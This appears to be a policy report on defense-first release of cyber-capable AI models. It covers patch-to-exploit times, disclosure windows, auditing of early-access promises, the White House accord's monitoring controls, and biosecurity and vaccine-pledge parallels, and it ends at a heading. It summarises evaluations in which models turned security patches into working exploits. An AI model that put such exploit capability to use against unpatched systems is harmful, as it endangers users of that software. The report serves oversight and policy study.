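Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and calls the gap "a preparation time" for defenders. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing center CAISI, likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed similarly in cybersecurity to a closed model from February. AISI warns that these results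 don't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April. An analyst who reports L should name the test and the score that decide tG before the results come in. Otherwise the analyst could too easily pick a hard test to make the head start look long, or an easy one to make the threat look urgent.

### From patch to attack in hours

The formula includes installation time because attackers can work out a flaw by studying its patch. This used to take experts weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

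In Anthropic's tests, Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes code changes before it ships them, so Firefox users would not have received the patch behind that first exploit for another 18 days. For 21 Windows flaws, the model built another eight exploits without source code, for about $2,000 each in usage costs. Microsoft had rated 14 of those 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of the 14.

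By autumn an open-weight model could turn some public security fixes into working exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The whole project cost over $100,000 including setup, and similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack.

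These times were measured in a laboratory, and real attackers also have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. Field data from 2026 covers how attackers get in more than how quickly they do it. According to Hive Security, Verizon's annual breach report found that exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches.

Still, the laboratory times suggest that defenders can gain most by getting patches installed faster. If an attacker needs two days to turn a patch into an exploit and users take up to 45 days to install the patch, the last users are exposed for 43 days. If installation takes at most 7 days, they are exposed for only 5. Earlier access to a model, however early, would not protect people who install patches late as well as this would.

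### A shorter disclosure window

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that its disclosure window would shorten in January 2027 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old window was based on the assumptions that flaws get fixed at human speed and that two people rarely find the same one. Models can now help write the fixes, and when someone finds a flaw with one model, someone else is increasingly likely to find it with another.

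An October case shows how this can happen. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several parties used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on. One of the original researchers told Dan Lorenc, who ships builds of PHP, that something was coming, and Lorenc's team found the same flaw that night. The team knew which program to search, so its discovery wasn't fully independent, but such hints are common once a dozen people are preparing a fix. Lorenc then shipped the repaired version early, and news of the flaw came out more than six hours ahead of plan.

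How much a shorter window helps depends on how often such rediscoveries happen. If the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is p per day, the chance that it stays private for n days is

(1 − p)^n

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 1 percent per day, the flaw has a 40 percent chance of staying private for 90 days and a 74 percent chance for 30 days. At 0.1 percent per day, those chances rise to 91 and 97 percent, so the shorter window gains little. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery but gave no rate. Publishing the rate would let outsiders judge the choice of window.

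The burden falls mostly on maintainers. If a patch takes two weeks, 30 days is enough. But if most reports still have no known fix after five months, as seems to be true of the early ones, many flaws would become public before users have a fix. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure and says it will include a patch or other mitigation where possible, agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project, and work out longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new limits don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

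Deadlines work as a measure only if the company keeps them. In the same post, Anthropic said that some serious flaws were still unpublished after its existing 90-day limit, as Garrity had suspected since the summer. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

The measured head start can also grow without anyone installing patches sooner. Under the new policy, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch before publishing full details. If an analyst still uses that waiting period as a stand-in for installation time, r falls to 44 days and L for Mythos Preview rises from 4 days to 19.

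### Why a quiet month proves little

Even perfect data on patches and attacks would not show what would have happened without the head start. If few known attacks follow a capability jump, defenders may have used their time well, the danger may have been small all along, or attackers may have broken in without anyone noticing yet. A high number of attacks is just as hard to interpret, since there might have been far more without the head start.

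*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret such evidence as it arrives. Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was "little public evidence that much has changed". A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP, followed in what people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period.

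The calm weeks were weak evidence for the original argument in any case. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview and other models to fix flaws. They would not have had that time before an open release in April, so a quiet September can't show what such a release would have done, or that Glasswing kept September quiet.

Some organizations got access in April, some in June, and others had to wait. In principle, comparing how many break-ins each group suffered would help a little. But Anthropic chose the early partners because they were important, and important organizations attract more attacks and have better security teams. Drawing lots among equally qualified applicants would remove that problem, though it would be hard to defend to a hospital that wasn't chosen.

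A more practical test would give the newest open-weight model old code containing the flaws that defenders fixed during the head start, then count how many it can find and exploit on a set budget. Each success is a flaw that attackers could have used if nobody had repaired it. The testers should choose flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, as Xiao and colleagues did with Windows, so that the model hasn't already seen the answers. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would also address Epoch AI's question about spending. The result would still overstate the benefit somewhat, because other defenders might have found some of the flaws anyway and attackers would have ignored many of them.

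### Five figures for each quarter

An outside group could publish these without access to any company's internal records, though the first would be more exact if companies gave the dates on which each group of defenders started:

1. The net head start for each restricted model, worked out separately for each group of defenders, with the test that decides tG and a low and a high estimate of r.
2. The share of reports from each past quarter that have led to a fix after 30, 90 and 180 days, with unfixed reports left in the total. Saved copies of the ledger would give approximate dates.
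3. The share of machines running the repaired version of about twenty fixed programs, 7, 30 and 45 days after each patch. The list should include some that people update slowly, and mark as unknown any whose makers won't share figures.
4. The number of flaws credited to these programs that appear in CISA's catalogue, and whether the first known attack came before or after the patch.
5. The share of the previous quarter's repaired flaws that the best open-weight model can exploit in the old code for $1,000, roughly what Ament and colleagues spent on each version of Firefox.

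## Who could attest that a promise was kept?

The developer's records show when each group of defenders got a model, but few developers will make those records public. An independent party could read them and publish an attestation, a signed statement of what it checked and what it found. Companies already buy attestations about their emissions and the security of their cloud services, so most of the method exists.

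### What an auditor signs

Accountants in many countries follow an international standard called ISAE 3000 when they check something other than financial accounts. The company makes a written claim, and the auditor measures it against agreed criteria, gathers evidence and signs an opinion. The criteria matter most. No auditor could attest that "defenders benefited first", because two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree. An auditor could attest that "vetted defenders had access 60 days before general release" if "vetted", "access" and "general release" were defined.

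An auditor can give either reasonable assurance or a weaker form called limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely, then states that the claim is correct in all material respects ("material" means large enough to affect a reader's decisions). For limited assurance, the auditor does less testing, often relying heavily on interviews and comparisons of the company's own figures, and states only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

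An auditor can also report findings without giving an opinion. Under a related standard, ISRS 4400, the client and the auditor agree on a list of procedures. The auditor carries out exactly those procedures and reports the result of each, and readers draw their own conclusions. The standard does not require the auditor to be independent of the client, so a promise that relies on agreed-upon procedures has to include that requirement.

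Software companies more often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an American accounting firm assesses a company's controls over security and sometimes related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a single day, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. Here is roughly what each kind of work would produce for a 60-day promise to 40 organizations:

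| Type of work | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, the company's claim is correct in all material respects. |
| Limited assurance | We found nothing to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Of the 40 organizations, 37 had used the model by 1 March. |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | The controls over account approval worked from January to June. |

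The SOC 2 sentence does not mention the 60 days, but it would still help an auditor check them, because access logs that any engineer can edit are poor evidence.

### Sixty days, step by step

Suppose Company X signs this claim: "Forty vetted organizations could use Model M from 1 March 2027. No other customer could use any version of it before 30 April." The two dates are 60 days apart.

The criteria need to rule out easy ways of meeting the wording of the promise without fulfilling its purpose. An organization counts as vetted if it is on a list whose fingerprint X published before 1 March. Its access starts with its first successful request to the model, because an unused account provides no protection. General release starts when any customer outside the list can get an answer from Model M. X's own staff and government testers are exempt, and X gives the auditor a list of their accounts.

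| Records | What the auditor does | Exceptions the auditor must report |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Compares all 40 names with the published fingerprint and X's vetting files | Names added later; organizations that skipped vetting |
| Contracts | Reads all 40 | Start dates after 1 March; terms that prevent ordinary security work |
| Access logs | Takes each organization's first successful request from the original server logs, and asks all 40 for their own records | Late or missing requests; gaps in the logs; dates that disagree |
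| Release records | Traces every version of Model M, including those sold through cloud companies | Versions under other names; access switched on early |
| Billing data | Searches all accounts for Model M charges before 30 April | Any paying user outside the list |
| Exempt accounts | Examines a random sample of 60 | Customers using a staff account |

The auditor should search all the billing data instead of sampling it. If X has 10,000 customers and quietly gave one of them early access, a random sample of 60 accounts would miss that customer more than 99 times in 100, while a database query would check every account. The auditor also has to search the access logs, because free access doesn't appear in the billing data. Sampling is better suited to the exempt accounts, since a person has to review each one.

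Now suppose that 37 organizations used the model by 1 March, two first got access on 9 March, and one never got it. A report on agreed-upon procedures would list these facts, and a reader could work out that two defenders had 52 days instead of 60. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also have to decide whether three failures out of 40 are material, and would probably qualify its opinion by stating that the claim is correct except for those three. If X had promised access to "at least 35 organizations", the claim would have passed.

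Agreed-upon procedures look like the best place to start. They cost less than a full opinion, and readers see every exception instead of a single verdict. But the auditor checks only what the steps cover, and the company helps write the steps. If X published the steps before 1 March, critics could point out a missing one in time for it to be added.

### Five kinds of checker

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Right to publish |
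|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on contracts, logs and bills; weak on models | Professional rules, but the developer pays | Set by contract |
| Security firms hired by the developer | The findings they review | Strong on software flaws | The developer pays and can send more work | Set by contract |
| Nonprofit evaluators | By invitation | Strong on models; less used to billing records | Usually better, depending on funding | Negotiated each time |
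| Government bodies | By voluntary agreement | Strong on testing models and on attackers | No fee from the developer, but political pressure | The government decides |
| Partners | Their own accounts | Know exactly when they got in | Depend on the developer for access | Depends on their confidentiality terms |

The six security firms that review Glasswing's findings already come close to filling one of these roles. Unlike an accountant, they can attest to whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. But they see only the findings Anthropic sends them, so they can't attest to who received the model or when.

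The nonprofit evaluator METR has worked under broader terms. In 2026, OpenAI gave two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to test one of its internal systems, and METR published a report in October. Checking the 60-day promise would require less sensitive material, mainly dates and customer names, and more bookkeeping than research. Three weeks of access, fixed in advance, would not cover the whole period unless the evaluators came at the end.

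Governments do not depend on developers' fees, but they have other reasons to stay silent. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements that let it evaluate models before release and receive information afterwards. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows a great deal about real attackers, but most of its work is secret. It also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a use for unfixed flaws.

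The American review process is secret too. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets new models (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish the thresholds that trigger a review. To help outsiders check a defense-first promise, the government could also confirm the date it first received a model. The date would not reveal how to attack anything, and the company could not then tell outsiders that the model became ready later.

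The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more, including estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But it tests what models can do, and American companies have no duty to show it their customer contracts.

Partners could provide evidence most easily, since each could publish one signed line with the date of its first successful request. Glasswing's partners may have been able to do this since Anthropic loosened their terms in May. But a partner that hopes for early access to the next model has little reason to embarrass the company, and no partner can tell whether an outsider also had the model. An accounting firm could collect the partners' dates, search the company's records for anyone else who had access, and hire an evaluator to confirm that both groups received the same model.

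### The auditors of the White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, though for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

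Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
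3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Accounts differ on how firmly the companies bound themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that they used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards. Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US government. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and he says any government lawyer would have struck out "believe" and "should". Mascellino reads the text more generously and reports that the companies committed to the measures whether or not lawmakers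 later require them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

The companies have since added dates. After a meeting in early December with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, the White House published these commitments, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

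| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

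Outsiders can easily check whether a company met the hiring deadline if it names its auditor. But they would learn little about the audits from this, because the companies set no deadline for finishing them. Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so at first the auditor may have little to audit against. This could help if the auditor gets to comment on weak standards before the company adopts them. But if the auditor helps to write the standards, its later audits will partly assess its own work.

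Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and so stands to gain from stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. The voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 had a similar gap. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted then that some of them involved third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing.

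The accord does not cover defense-first promises. Its four layers all concern whether a company can monitor and control its models, not who gets a model first, how long a head start lasts, or whether anybody spends the credits a company has offered. An auditor could therefore approve every control at a company that had given defenders no early access.

The accord could still help indirectly. Controls that monitor a model's abilities during training should leave a record of when the company first noticed a capability jump. Outsiders cannot learn that date today, but an auditor who already has those records could confirm it in one sentence. Any of the six companies could also ask the auditor to check its defense-first promises, at little extra cost.

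Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which are very complex. This is a fair worry about auditing a model's safety, but it applies much less to a promise about access, which an auditor can mostly check with contracts and server logs.

### AVERI's four levels

The most detailed proposal for such auditors came out eight months before the accord. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI companies. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from people who work at AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not trying to become the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot projects.

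*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors with access to private information to verify companies' safety and security claims, and to examine the whole company as well as its models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and gives January 2026 estimates of how soon each would be practical. The last column of this table applies the levels to Company X.

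| Level | Time and access | Ready? | What it could do for the 60-day promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | Now | Compare the versions, but mostly trust X's statement of the dates |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; records of decisions and computing use, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Check the dates against internal records |
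| AAL-3, high | Several years; full view of all models, authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet | Look for versions that X did not mention |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of systems, hardware and management | Not yet | Rule out forged records |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They warn that audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. That warning probably matters less for a promise about access than for most safety claims. To lie about the dates, Company X would need its 40 customers to go along, while two or three employees might be enough to falsify the record of an internal safety test.

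They also describe a problem they call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor checks the best-known system while the company runs others, such as previews for partners or versions tuned for a single customer. The audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead. An auditor of Company X, for example, might correctly confirm that nobody bought Model M early but miss that a large bank was using a closely related model under another name. The release records in the procedure above are meant to reveal such cases.

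Another of their errors, configuration drift, happens when a company changes the filters, tools or hidden instructions around a model. The weights stay the same, but the audit no longer describes what customers use. If X tightened the defenders' filters on Model M on 10 March, defenders would have had the promised model for nine days and a weaker one for the rest of the period. So the auditor should also sample the settings on several dates, a step the procedure leaves out. The simplest way would be for X to log each change to the defenders' filters and let the auditor test a few.

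Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. A finding about past access is unusual because it does not become outdated. If 37 organizations had Model M by 1 March, that will still be true in five years.

### Audit duties in law

Legislators have so far been more willing to require disclosure than audits. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by disclosing that. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies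 mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in Congress, would require independent audits and security testing for the most advanced systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

For companies that sign it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the state laws. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to another that the company has already shown to be safe enough, or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The company then reports the results to the EU's AI Office.

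The code also lists safety measures that a company may choose from, including giving a model to vetted users first and widening access gradually. A company that described such a plan to the AI Office would be making something close to a defense-first promise to a regulator. The AI Office could then ask whether the company followed the plan, though the code does not require an outside auditor to check the dates. SB 53 could help in a similar way, since it forbids certain false statements about a developer's risks and its compliance with its own plan.

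### When the client pays

Company X would choose its auditor, pay the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm again. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to interpret a doubtful case in X's favor. The best-known example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there, such as consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

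Some of the best evidence on how to reduce auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with several hundred factories that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

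The six companies that signed the accord could copy most of this. They could pay into a common fund in proportion to revenue, have an outsider pick each company's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, and set aside money for a second firm to repeat a tenth of the checks. Drawing lots works only if there are enough qualified firms without ties to the companies, and there may not be many yet. Brundage and colleagues propose milder safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a body modeled on the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors.

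Another difficulty, besides payment, is that a company can keep an unwelcome report to itself. Customers usually see SOC 2 reports only under confidentiality terms. Under AVERI's proposal, boards and some regulators would get the full audit report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. This is reasonable for a safety audit, since a full report could describe weaknesses useful to attackers. A report on the 60-day promise would contain no such details. X could let the auditor publish the number of organizations, when each first used the model, the date of general release and every exception, while keeping the organizations' names private.

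The contract should therefore set a publication date and let the auditor publish whatever it has found by then. X could correct factual errors before publication but could not delay or veto the report. X should also have to announce any change of auditor promptly, as American public companies must do within four business days, so that it could not quietly dismiss an auditor who was about to report a failure.

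AVERI expects companies to be able to fix some problems before an auditor publishes. That makes sense for a weak password but not for a missed date. Company X cannot restore the eight days that the two organizations lost in May, so the auditor should report the exceptions regardless of what X has done since.

A harder problem is that an auditor can confirm every step of a process that achieves little. The accord's auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so a company with a single weak control would pass if that control worked as designed. The 60-day promise has the same weakness. An auditor could confirm that all 40 organizations had Model M on time, even if they were limited to ten requests a day or had nobody free to read the results.

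Technical testing can close part of this gap. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. For Company X, an evaluator could give Model M a fixed set of security tasks through a defender's account, under the same limits as the defender, and compare the score with the one X announced. The auditor could also report how many of the 40 organizations used the model in at least four different weeks. With these checks, a company that had handed out 40 nearly useless accounts would no longer get a clean report, though neither check shows that anyone became safer.

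## What do comparable pledges in biosecurity show?

Most of the AI companies' promises to defenders are less than a year old, so there has been little time to see whether the companies keep them. Biosecurity has older promises. DNA suppliers have promised since 2009 to turn away dangerous orders, and outsiders have tested this by placing orders. Under a framework from 2011, influenza vaccine makers agree to set aside part of their output for the World Health Organization (WHO), and outsiders can read the contracts. Governments have promised since 1975 not to make biological weapons, and outsiders can compare their declarations with other evidence.

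### DNA suppliers that promised to screen

Researchers buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and somebody could misuse an order to get part of a dangerous germ. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London apartment. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the delivery drew attention, and in 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a common screening protocol.

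Under the protocol, members compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, as Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reported at the time. They check who the customer is, keep records, refuse or report suspicious orders, and comply with the law. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) puts its share at more than half of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The protocol does not bind other suppliers, who can save money by not screening. The cost of screening matters more as DNA gets cheaper, because a person still has to review doubtful orders.

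Outsiders can read the protocol and see which companies have joined, but they cannot see the orders or how members handled them. A company has to demonstrate its screening to become a member, but as of 2022 the consortium did not require another test after that.

In a test made public in 2024, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Edison, Toner and Esvelt, ordered DNA from the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Consortium members did hardly any better than other suppliers, with 12 of 13 shipping the DNA compared with 24 of 25. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from membership, but a customer or regulator who had treated membership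 as proof of good screening would have been wrong.

It is less clear whether the members broke their promise. They had promised to screen orders, not to catch every dangerous one, and the test does not show whether a company skipped the check or ran it and found nothing wrong. The orders were also legal. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that suppliers do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorized people but have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate. He mostly blames governments for not requiring security across the industry.

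The test also covered only screening as companies practiced it in October 2023, as UNMC notes, and members may have improved since. Only a repeat of the test would show whether they have. EBRC, an American research consortium for engineering biology, planned a larger round for 2024 and 2025 with help from suppliers, police and security agencies. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design that varies both the customer and the risk of the order, which would help to show whether a failure came from checking the sequence or the buyer.

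Repeated tests also need agreement on which orders should be flagged. Most suppliers built their screening systems for their own use, with different reference databases and methods, and official guidance is ambiguous about some sequences. Two careful companies could therefore disagree about the same order. *Progress and Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes work on a common set of sequences for comparing screening tools. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, which includes screening requirements for makers of synthetic genes. IBBIS, a biosecurity organization in Geneva, offers free screening software and helps develop standards. These efforts make good screening easier to define, but a supplier can still ignore them.

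### American rules in waiting

The US government tried to change that by setting a condition on research funding. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024) called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Anyone who received federal money for life-science research was to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework. This put the duty on buyers and gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply.

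The evidence of compliance was thin, however. In Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, the company "self-attests" in a few lines that it complies and agrees to update the statement if that changes. The document does not state how many orders the company screened or refused, or whether anyone tested its compliance.

Even this arrangement has been in doubt since 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Sixteen months later, the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, still described the new version as forthcoming. AEI found in February 2026 that screening remained voluntary. That June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for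 compulsory screening and recordkeeping.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccine

The closest parallel to a defense-first release commitment comes from influenza. Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, which countries send to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. In the 2000s, Indonesia stopped sharing its samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, objecting that companies used such samples to make vaccines that poorer countries struggled to buy. In 2011, WHO's members agreed to a bargain, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

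Under the framework, a company that receives these samples has to sign a contract with WHO called a Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2, or SMTA2. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs picks at least two of six commitments from the model text that WHO drew up:

- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line;
- reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices;
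- donate a set number of antiviral treatments;
- reserve a set number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices;
- license its technology to makers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it free of royalties.

A footnote allows negotiators to settle on anything from 5 to 20 percent instead of 10. The first nine vaccine makers to sign agreed to these shares of their output:

| Maker | Donated | Reserved at affordable prices | Total |
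|---|---|---|---|
| Sanofi Pasteur | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Novartis | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| MedImmune | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Five others, including Sinovac and the Serum Institute of India | 8% | 2% | 10% |

A company that chose the first two commitments at their standard rates would have owed 20 percent. Seven of the nine negotiated that down to a total of 10 percent. Some of the commitments to reserve doses are even below the 5 percent in the footnote. WHO publishes the signed contracts, so outsiders can compare what a company agreed to with the model text.

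The contract does better than any AI company's promise on the six questions. It binds a named company. An influenza pandemic triggers the duty, and the company cannot decide for itself whether there is one. The contract sets the share at 10 percent of production and requires delivery in "real time", so WHO does not have to wait until paying customers have their doses. The model text also provides for binding arbitration if the parties cannot settle a dispute. The contract is weaker on evidence, because WHO can count the doses it receives but needs reliable figures for the company's total output to know whether they are 10 percent of it.

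WHO can also track the samples. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, a public online system records each transfer, and every shipment includes a notice that the recipient must sign an SMTA2. Recipients may normally pass samples only to others that have signed. WHO lists 15 agreements with vaccine and antiviral makers, and reviews its contracts with manufacturers at least every four years to check that they would still work in a pandemic.

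### A contract still waiting for its emergency

By the framework's fifteenth anniversary in 2026, WHO had signed more than 100 SMTA2s, most of them with universities and research institutes. *15 years of PIP implementation*, a WHO report, estimates that WHO has secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. Nobody knows how much of this vaccine would arrive, because the contracts have never been used in a pandemic. The last influenza pandemic began in 2009, two years before the framework existed, and COVID-19 did not trigger the contracts because it is not influenza.

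The bargain does have a record on payments. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay toward pandemic preparedness every year, and WHO has collected $350 million. A missed payment would show up within a year, but a maker's inability to deliver its vaccine might go unnoticed until people needed the doses.

The framework already has two visible weaknesses. Makers have to sign only if they receive physical samples from the network, and some can instead work from a virus's genetic sequence or get samples directly from a country. When the first nine makers had signed, another nine that had benefited from the network had not. The signed contracts also excuse a company if a government seizes its vaccine or forbids exports. In 2009 the Australian government told the manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before sending vaccine to the United States. If a government did something similar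 under the framework, WHO could get no vaccine from a company even though the company had not broken its contract.

### What happened to COVAX

COVID-19 showed how serious that second weakness can be. COVAX was an international program that bought vaccines for rich and poor countries. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it, said the original aim was to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021. By 30 December, COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million, more than 309 million of them that month, according to the UNICEF count in Press Herald's *Covax Facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022).

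Fewer than half of the promised doses therefore arrived that year. COVAX had meanwhile lowered its target to 930 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine*, and it delivered 98 percent of that figure. Anyone who saw only the later target would have thought the program had almost kept its promise.

At one point in 2021, COVAX had firm commitments for 2.3 billion doses, but manufacturers had made only 350 million of its purchased doses available, or 15 percent. Gavi's *COVAX Key Strategic Issues* attributes the shortfall to export bans, technical delays and manufacturers that served other customers first. The largest setback came when India redirected the Serum Institute's vaccine to its own population during a severe wave of infections. Seth Berkley, then head of Gavi, told Michigan Public (2021) that the program lost 350 million expected doses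 as a result. These are separate from the 350 million doses that manufacturers had made available.

COVAX had to compete for doses with governments that had often signed earlier, so it could wait a long time even after placing a firm order. The "real time" clause in the influenza contracts addresses this problem in principle, but it would not have stopped India's export ban. UNICEF tracked when doses arrived in each country, which gave COVAX a count that did not depend on the manufacturers, and everyone could see the shortfall growing months before the year ended.

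### A binding share for every pandemic

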